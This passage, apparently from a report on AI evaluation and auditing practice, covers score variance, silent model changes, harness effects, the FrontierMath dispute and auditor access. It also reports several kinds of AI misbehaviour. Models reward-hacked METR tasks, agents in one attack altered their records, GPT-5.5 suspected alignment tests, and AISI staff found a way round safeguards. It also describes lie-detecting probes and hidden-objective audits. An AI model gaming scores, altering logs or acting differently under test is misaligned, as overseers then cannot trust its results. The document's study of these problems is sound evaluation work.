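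OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the same virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. The makers had not yet published their recommendation to use the harder format when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from it. But OpenAI had recorded the format it used, which allowed others to work out later what had happened.

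#### The version and the settings

A second reviewer who wants to rerun a test has to know which model to run and how to set it up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that they often omit these details. Among the papers whose full text could be analysed, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off, but only 21.2% of the full texts on such models stated which setting was used.

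Because of the missing dates, Gringras and Salahshoor also had to estimate when many of the models were tested to measure how far each lagged behind the best one available at the time. On the capability index they used, the median lag was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, but only 3.52 across the 746 that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index. This difference doesn't prove the estimates wrong, since authors who record dates may also choose newer models, but stating the testing date in each paper would have removed the doubt.

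Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist on the model's version and configuration, for studies that existing medical and scientific checklists don't cover. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines public information about models, benchmarks and test runs into one record and shows what is missing. It is designed to avoid giving evaluators another form to fill in. The software also traces a headline score to what the testers measured. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of that benchmark.

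They ran the software on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second party's figure to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Without a record of the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from the settings or from a mistake.

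The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the cards, treats a blank field as a claim nobody has made rather than an error. That seems right, because an evaluator may have kept excellent logs on a private server, where no public database would include them.

#### The raw records

The scheme closest to an auditor's working papers comes from governments. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*. This guide for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests advises them to keep complete logs of the model under test and of any second model that grades its answers. They should store the logs with the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, and the prompts and settings. They should also label each run as debugging, development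 or final.

Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and abandoned, and why. This advice for AI is stricter than the FRC's, which lets auditors discard superseded drafts. Abandoned test runs should be kept because they are results, unlike old drafts of a memo, which are usually just worse versions of it. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions and publishes the best score. Some of the winning margin will be luck, and a second reviewer can detect this only from the other nine runs. The Network therefore recommends choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

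This documentation takes money and staff time. The Network doesn't specify which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. Its guide also doesn't cover agents, for which records are harder to keep.

### Records for agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps, run programs, change files and visit websites. A second reviewer needs to reconstruct both what the agent did and the environment in which it did it, and researchers often describe the environment poorly. *AGENT-O*, a 2026 study, examined 279 papers on healthcare agents. Of the papers it could assess, it rated 26% incomplete on evaluation, 85% incomplete on how the agent was built and run, and 78% incomplete on provenance and reproducibility, so a reader could more often learn how an agent was scored than how to rebuild it. The study counts a partial description as incomplete, and most of the papers it rated incomplete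 gave part of the information.

The most important record is the full transcript, with every instruction, tool call, output and error message. The evaluator should store it where the agent can't change it, since agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of the records.

The evaluator also needs to record the versions of the surrounding software and save copies of any web pages the task depends on. A task can become easier when a program gains a new feature, or impossible when a website closes. Scoring code can change too, so the file should include the code exactly as it ran. If another model did the grading, the file should include the instructions that model was given and the explanation it produced for each grade.

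Excluded runs are easy to lose and can change the result. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 attempts, 12 end when the test computer crashes, and the agent passes 55 of the other 88. The success rate is 62.5% if the crashed runs are left out and 55% if they count as failures. Leaving them out is fair if a power cut caused the crashes, but not if the agent filled the disk with its own files. A second reviewer can judge whether the exclusion was fair if the evaluator kept the 12 transcripts and wrote down the rule for excluding them, preferably before seeing any scores.

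Evaluators have to make some decisions that no rule covers. For example, if an agent finds the solution to a security puzzle on someone's blog, one evaluator may count this as resourcefulness and another as cheating. The file should show which attempts raised the question, what the evaluator decided and why, and whether a colleague disagreed. Otherwise, a second reviewer who gets a different total can't tell whether the cause is a difference of opinion or an error.

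### The UK institute's requirements

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, turned some of these ideas into requirements. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what outside developers must do to have a new test added to the institute's collection for AI systems that act on their own.

Developers must build the test in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, which records runs in a common format. To guard against tests that nobody could pass, they must submit a log in which a human or a leading model completes at least one task, or one from each category if the test has several. They must also run the test on a leading model and read the logs by hand, looking for connection errors, broken tools and other faults that would make a capable model look weak. Any scoring program they write needs automated tests.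 A reviewer from the institute examines the code before accepting it.

Several practices that matter for agents are only recommended, including fixing the versions of all software, making the agent's decisions easy to follow in the logs, and replacing live websites with saved copies.

The institute asks for a log in which a reviewer can see a completed task, rather than an assurance that one was completed. But one completed task per category is a weak requirement. τ-Bench Airline has many faulty tasks, yet it could easily have met this condition because models regularly solved some of the others. The manual reading might have caught some of the faults, depending on how many logs the developer read and how carefully.

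The standard also applies to a test before others start using it. Anyone who later runs the test and publishes a score still has to record the runs they excluded and the judgement calls they made.

### Do checklists reward form over substance?

An evaluator can complete every item on a reporting checklist and still do poor work. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, and Staufer and colleagues graded reports on the same basis. A frank, complete description of a worthless test could therefore score well under either scheme. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues also complain that checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have not widely adopted them.

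Financial regulators have already faced the question of what an auditor must document. The PCAOB wants working papers to support each step that an auditor has ticked off and initialled. The FRC considers a separate checklist unnecessary where the file already shows that the auditor complied. For example, a signed engagement letter is enough to show that the auditor agreed terms with the client.

Checklists for AI also require more judgement than their format suggests. Reed and colleagues had two people separately grade the report for most of the tests they covered. All three authors then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and then invited the companies to object. Another team might have given somewhat different marks, so small differences between developers' scores mean little.

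Still, the omissions Reed and colleagues found were not trivial. A reader with a checklist would have noticed that Google's report was missing human scores and known to ask for them. This is good evidence that checklists help readers find gaps, but it is not evidence that evaluators with fuller reports do better work, because neither Reed and colleagues nor Staufer and colleagues compared the completeness of a report with the accuracy of its findings.

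A more direct test is to give the file to a qualified stranger and see whether they can get from the evidence to the conclusion. Qin and Tong did something like this when they tried to recompute old results, mostly without success. Evaluators could run a small version before publishing by asking a colleague from another team to recalculate one headline number and explain one excluded run without asking any questions.

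## Why can two careful evaluators get different results from the same model?

A second evaluator who has the full file and reruns the same tests will still usually get a different score. The difference may be due to chance, or the two evaluators may have tested different things under the same name. Readers can tell which only if both reports contain enough detail.

### How far apart can chance put two scores?

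In the earlier example, a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, then 55 of the same 100 on a rerun, then 40 of 100 new tasks. How much of the difference between two scores can be explained by chance depends on whether the tasks changed.

If an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from a very large pool, and the model would solve 60% of the pool, the score has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), which is about 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 13.6 points. Two evaluators who each draw 100 fresh tasks could therefore report 53% and 66% without either having made a mistake, but a drop from 60% to 40% needs another explanation.

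Scores on the same tasks should agree more closely, because the choice of tasks no longer adds random variation. Suppose the model always solves 50 of the 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 60, and only those 20 tasks can change the score from run to run. The variance of the score is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so two runs will differ by no more than about 6.2 points 95% of the time. The rerun score of 55 is within that range. A score of 50 would fall outside it, but an evaluator who mistakenly applied the 13.6-point range would accept it.

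Real models show a similar pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR runs each task six times. If both evaluators in the example did the same and averaged the results, the range for a rerun would shrink from 6.2 points to about 2.5. For fresh tasks it would shrink only from 13.6 to about 12.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks each evaluator drew. An evaluator making a claim about a whole kind of work should therefore add more tasks before adding more runs. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for METR's 2025 scores. With 14 tasks, each one accounts for about seven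 points of the score in that range.

The scope of a review should state in advance how close a repeat must come to the original score. In the example, it could require a rerun on the same tasks to land within six points and a replication on new tasks to land within 14, with any larger gap to be investigated. One honest pair in 20 will miss such a target by chance, so a miss doesn't prove that either evaluator made a mistake. If the parties choose the range after seeing both scores, each can pick one that suits it. The first evaluator also has to run each task more than once and report the results task by task, because a score of 60% alone is not enough to calculate the six-point range.

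### Is it still the same model?

Most evaluators access a model through a company's servers and specify it by name. The company can change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its hardware without changing the name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Tests of GPT-4o run that week and the next were therefore tests of different systems with the same name.

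Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) write in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that when a rerun fails, the second evaluator can't tell whether the first result was wrong, the two methods differed, or the system changed. They also checked whether it helps to look at the short code that OpenAI's older interface returns with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months in spring 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four names with a fixed date, which users take to mean a frozen version, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each.

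A new code doesn't prove that the model itself changed, because the code also depends on software and hardware. There is some evidence that much of the variation is harmless. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored one of the same dated models from June to December 2025 with a very sensitive test and detected no change in its behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two periods don't overlap.

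Researchers have developed several ways to detect a change from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a company's service with a trusted copy of the model:

1. Send about 25 prompts to both, roughly ten times each.
2. Measure how closely the answers match, position by position.
3. Check whether answers from the service differ from the copy's answers more than the copy's answers differ from one another.
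4. Work out how large a gap chance would produce, for instance by shuffling the two piles of answers together many times and measuring again.

They applied this to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In trials with known alterations, such as compressing the model to save money, the test typically caught about 77% of them, so a service that passes may still have been altered. No trusted copy of a closed model exists outside the company, so an auditor can only compare today's answers with older ones from the same service.

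Chauvin and colleagues made regular monitoring far cheaper. Some services report the probability the model gave each candidate for the next word, which reveals more than the chosen word alone. For more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services from ten providers and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They estimate that this costs 14 cents a year per service, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none among OpenAI's 19 services. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. None confirmed one, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

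Only 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them, using prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to pick either of two next words. Even a tiny change in the model then noticeably changes how often it picks each one.

None of these tests identifies what changed. For *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), Leshin, Shah and colleagues monitored one model, Kimi K2, at several hosting companies. In November 2025 the service run by its maker, Moonshot, stayed stable, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. When a third host triggered an alarm in December, its staff explained that they had moved the model to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

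Such differences between hosts can outweigh every other influence on a score. The Decoder reported on tests by Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, in which one model, GLM-4.6, answered about 80% of a set of hard science questions correctly at some hosts and under 40% at others. An evaluator should therefore name the host. Saving the model's answers to a few fixed prompts on the first and last day of testing would also help, because a second evaluator can send the same prompts and compare the answers. If the answers have shifted, a failed rerun is weak evidence against the original result. This check can detect ordinary changes, but a company that recognises the prompts could defeat it by preparing its answers.

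### The harness and the budget

Two evaluators may run the same model with different software, settings and computing resources. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness moved the same model's score on a well-known programming benchmark by up to 15 points, according to The Decoder. Four popular software packages for running the science questions also use different prompts and different amounts of randomness, and The Decoder reported that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Anthropic found that when the test computer has a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can end an attempt that would have succeeded.

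In May 2026, OpenAI addressed these problems in a guide for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The guide divides evaluators' claims into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | What to report about it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for such a user, and what it cost |
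| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a harness or set of harnesses fixed in advance | The shared set-up and its known limits |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

Suppose one evaluator tests every model with the same plain harness and reports a score of 60 for one of them, while another builds the best possible harness for that model and reports 70. Both can be right, because the first is comparing models and the second is looking for the most this model can do. It would be a mistake to read 60 as the model's limit.

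OpenAI gives an example for each kind of claim. In hacking tests on its own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the important details available. As an example of a fair comparison, OpenAI cites METR, which reported changing its tasks and testing software and then retested models on the new system. For safeguards, it describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way round GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, then built a harness that reused the method across many requests. Testing with harmful questions alone would have made those protections look stronger.

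The budget, usually a limit on how many tokens the model may process per task, can affect results as much as the harness. OpenAI reports that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one of AISI's hacking tests improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't state whether the 59% means percentage points or a score 1.59 times as high. A model that began at 20% would reach 79% in the first case and about 32% in the second, so the figure is ambiguous without the underlying scores.

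Evaluators can get different results from the same model if they set different token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a person roughly two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same reliability rose to roughly 14 hours. But on a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, probably because it had no good way to check its own answers.

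AISI still uses the smaller 2.5 million limit for its regular comparisons because, without it, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. A single attempt costs little, averaging about $10 at AISI's 50 million limit, but running 100 tasks six times each at that price would cost about $6,000.

A reader can often spot a tight token budget from how the failures ended. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model failed 40 of 100 tasks, and that 12 of those failures ended when it ran out of tokens. A second evaluator with a larger budget finds that the model solves ten of those 12. The difference in budget then explains why one evaluator reports 60% and the other 70%. If the first report had given only the 60% score, the evaluators might have spent weeks looking for an error.

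### What counts as a success?

Two evaluators can also read the same logs and count successes differently. In the example, six of the 60 successes came from cheating, such as looking up the answer. An evaluator who counts these as successes reports 60%, one who counts them as failures reports 54%, and one who excludes them reports 57% (54 of 94).

The choice can matter far more than that. METR's headline measure, the time horizon, is the length of task (in human working time) at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes were reward hacking, where the model exploited a shortcut to get credit without doing the work. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

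METR (2026) published three figures for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Publishing all three was still much more useful than publishing one, because another evaluator who gets 70 hours can see that they may agree with METR about what the model did and disagree only about how to score cheating.

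Evaluators must also choose whether to count refusals as failures. If the model solved 60 of 100 tasks and refused ten of the other 40, it solved 60% of all the tasks but 67% of those it attempted. Another evaluator whose copy of the model lacks the usual safeguards may see no refusals. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals.

Contamination, where a model has already seen the tasks or answers, can lead to different results if only one evaluator lets the model search the web. OpenAI recommends using private or new tasks where possible, and testing whether the model can recite details of a task before the task starts. Scores can also differ when one evaluator repairs broken tasks and the other doesn't. If ten of the 100 tasks lack a necessary file and the second evaluator restores it, the score could rise by as much as ten points. Both evaluators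 should list every task they repaired or removed and report the score with and without it.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn skills. It still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these attempts, and in none of the comparison cases. The correct answers are reassuring, but they may not show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. An evaluator with a more realistic test could get a different result, and wouldn't know why if they couldn't read the model's reasoning.

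### The playbook's author

OpenAI wants reports to cover the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the harness and the checks for all these distortions, subject to security and confidentiality. This is mostly good advice, and AISI reached the same view on budgets from its own data. But OpenAI is one of the companies being evaluated, and it asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. Codex may well be a strong harness, but evaluators should try others before accepting that. OpenAI's advice also omits some things readers would want to know, including whether the developer paid for the test and whether it has seen the questions. Both became an issue in a dispute over one of OpenAI's own models.

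### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms after a contractor complained publicly in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50, and OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

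Epoch has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told contributors. It wrote that the agreement did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract barred it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

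On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* noted that the December model was a prerelease version. BusinessGhana reported other possible reasons suggested by Epoch. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, allowed more computing, or tested on an older set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch used. Chance is not a good explanation, because it would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points with sets of those sizes.

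In December, OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but most people remembered the higher one. Without the settings behind each figure, they couldn't know which to expect from the product.

OpenAI's access to the problems is a weak explanation for the gap, because if o3 had learned the solutions in training, it should have had an advantage in Epoch's test too. Access could still have inflated both scores. The 50 problems with secret solutions offered a way to check this, but a model scoring 10% would solve about five of them, so only a large advantage would be visible.

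The same thing had happened with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods." But on GPQA, a set of science questions, most of the scores developers reported closely matched Epoch's own runs. A model can answer such questions without tools or a long series of steps, so differences between evaluators' harnesses have less effect on the score.

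After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public from the start. It already had the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Twelve of the 338 problems are public, and Epoch directs readers to the logs for those 12 to see how it ran the test.

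## How much access does a reviewer need?

Epoch AI had access only to the released model, so it couldn't establish why o3 scored lower in its test than in OpenAI's. Reviewers in this position usually ask for more access, but developers tend to resist because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. How much the extra access would help depends on what the reviewer wants to find out.

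### What a reviewer may be allowed to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. Some involve a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or its activations, the values it computes while processing an input.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Measuring success rates and collecting examples of failure |
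| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measuring more precisely with fewer queries |
| White-box | Inspect all weights and activations, and train the model further | Searching systematically for failures and hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a problem to its cause and choosing tests the developer skipped |

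Grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time. A black-box reviewer who asks 100 times will get an estimate typically off by about five percentage points, whereas a grey-box reviewer who can see the model's probabilities can read off 60% after asking once. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning they happened to produce.

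Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff as outside-the-box access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who couldn't query the main model, worked almost entirely with this kind of access.

Reviewers don't all use these labels the same way. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, as a white-box method. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it grey-box if the reviewer supplies only the examples. A reviewer should therefore list what they could do, because a reader can't tell from "grey-box access" alone whether the reviewer could fine-tune the model.

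### The case against relying on black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this access produces evidence about the specific system under review, works regardless of what is inside that system, and lets the auditor try new inputs. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box queries are useful but argue that they are not enough for a rigorous audit.

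A major argument for white-box access is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one odd phrase, it will pass almost any set of tests. A white-box reviewer can calculate how small changes to an input would move the model towards a bad output, and use that to guide the search instead of guessing. They can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger through the input.

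Black-box reviewers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The risk differs in each case, since an attacker may bypass a filter but can't extract information the model lacks. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases, because researchers have repeatedly undone a model's safety training with a small number of new examples.

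Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can compare the answers it gives conservatives and liberals, but only on questions the auditor thinks to ask. A white-box auditor can also test whether a user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't be, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence, though a failed search may only mean that the auditor's tool was too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

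In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but it doesn't extend to weights and activations.

Casper and colleagues note that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, so black-box methods are stronger here than their paper's title suggests. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, with full access to its internals, and then trying them on the closed one. A reviewer without white-box access to the target can use the same method, but if the attack fails, they won't know whether the target is safe or merely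 different from the open model.

Casper and colleagues draw mostly on studies of individual techniques, which show what a reviewer could do with more access but not how often an audit would reach a different conclusion. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, with a game in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the result concerns one hidden objective and doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, since the successful team had both.

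### Can more data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task, in place of a human auditor. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it had, and how large it was, using its size to represent the auditor's computing power. They trained probes for every combination and tested them on cases not used in training.

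They then drew lines joining the combinations of access and queries that performed equally well. If a line connects much access and few queries with little access and many queries, an auditor who is refused the first combination can ask for the second. The researchers call this trade-off an exchange rate, and it differed greatly across the three tasks.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data so that the size of this difference varied. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses to them.

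With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals by only 1 to 3. These differences are substantial, given that the hiring tool in the earlier example had a gap of only eight points between men and women. The result is expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs enough of them.

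#### Catching swapped answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query but reported the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute query so that it reversed the model's decision but otherwise looked plausible. The probe had to distinguish these responses from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

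When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score (how strongly it leaned towards yes or no) raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, probably because early layers retain more information about which input the model processed.

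These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be wrong, although the best combinations did better. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model. Goyal and colleagues think a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of activations than a single decision, but the auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect the fakes.

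#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction to deceive.

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
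| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer thus helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each deeper one added 0.01 or less. For this task, a developer could share only that layer with little loss to the auditor. But these are averages, and results differed between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which deeper layers kept helping and enough data could make up for having no access to internals.

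The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With maximum data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models chose a different answer from the one they would normally give, the probe did no better than chance on two of the models. Adding training transcripts usually lowered these scores slightly. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which the new kinds of lie don't involve. An auditor who tested such a detector only on the kinds of lie it was trained on would report 0.99 in good faith and greatly overstate its value.

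#### How far the results go

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, trained on artificial data. Real hiring tools and chatbots are far more complicated, so the exchange rates may not apply to them.

Goyal and colleagues also ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points, and their contour plots show the best of the 64 results on the test set. An auditor in the field doesn't know the right answers, so can't pick the best run. The contour plots therefore show how well an auditor could do with luck. The line plots, which average all 64 runs, are a better guide to what to expect. However, someone may invent a probe that gets more out of the same resources.

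The study's most important limitation for the dispute over white-box audits is that its probes only read activations. They couldn't fine-tune the models, attack them or look through their training data, which are the uses of deeper access that Casper and colleagues emphasise. The study is good evidence that reading more layers can bring little benefit, but not that a developer can safely refuse those other kinds of access.

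### When a company can fool the auditor

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This holds only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A company that can recognise the auditor's queries could answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers use, a practice known as fairwashing.

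In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) worked out when an auditor can detect that a company has changed its tool's answers to look fair. Suppose an auditor of a hiring tool has a private set of past applicants and knows which of them were suitable. The auditor can then check whether the tool's answers are both fair and plausible for a tool that does its job. If the company has changed the answers to look fair, the tool may reject obviously good applicants and accept obviously bad ones.

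This defence fails completely if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible. The company can then give answers that look both fair and plausible, as long as such a set of answers exists. Auditors who rely on a public dataset are therefore open to this manipulation, and they should keep their reference data private.

Private data may not be enough either. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits using US census records and photographs of celebrities, with between 100 and 5,000 queries. Companies could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. As the number of queries grew, the gap they could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four cases, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. Models that have not been manipulated rarely make mistakes about smiles, so altered answers stand out. Their answers differ more on harder questions, where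 altered answers can pass for ordinary errors.

These are worst-case results, because the researchers assumed that the company sees all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. An auditor who poses as a series of ordinary customers is harder to fool.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers regulators who must rely on an interface that the company provides for audits. Regulators with no other source will accept any set of answers that passes the fairness test, no matter how many queries they send. The paper's remedy is to add a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see.

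The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In one simulation, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time, so about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons would be normal for an honest company. Many more would be suspicious. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must establish the normal error rate independently, because the company could overstate it to hide manipulation.

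A company may also offer a simplified model to explain how its real one makes decisions. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved that if the real model treats two groups unequally, a simplified version will generally fail to reproduce the gap exactly, so an explanation that looks fairer than the real decisions does not prove that the company is being deceptive.

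An auditor can detect a dishonest explanation from the pattern of its errors. An honest explanation tends to misrepresent decisions about both groups in similar ways, while one built to hide bias errs in opposite directions for the two groups. In tests, a company that knew about this check and tried to evade it still had a visible gap of more than ten percentage points. The auditor needs only the explanation and the decisions that affected people have already received, which those people can hand over themselves.

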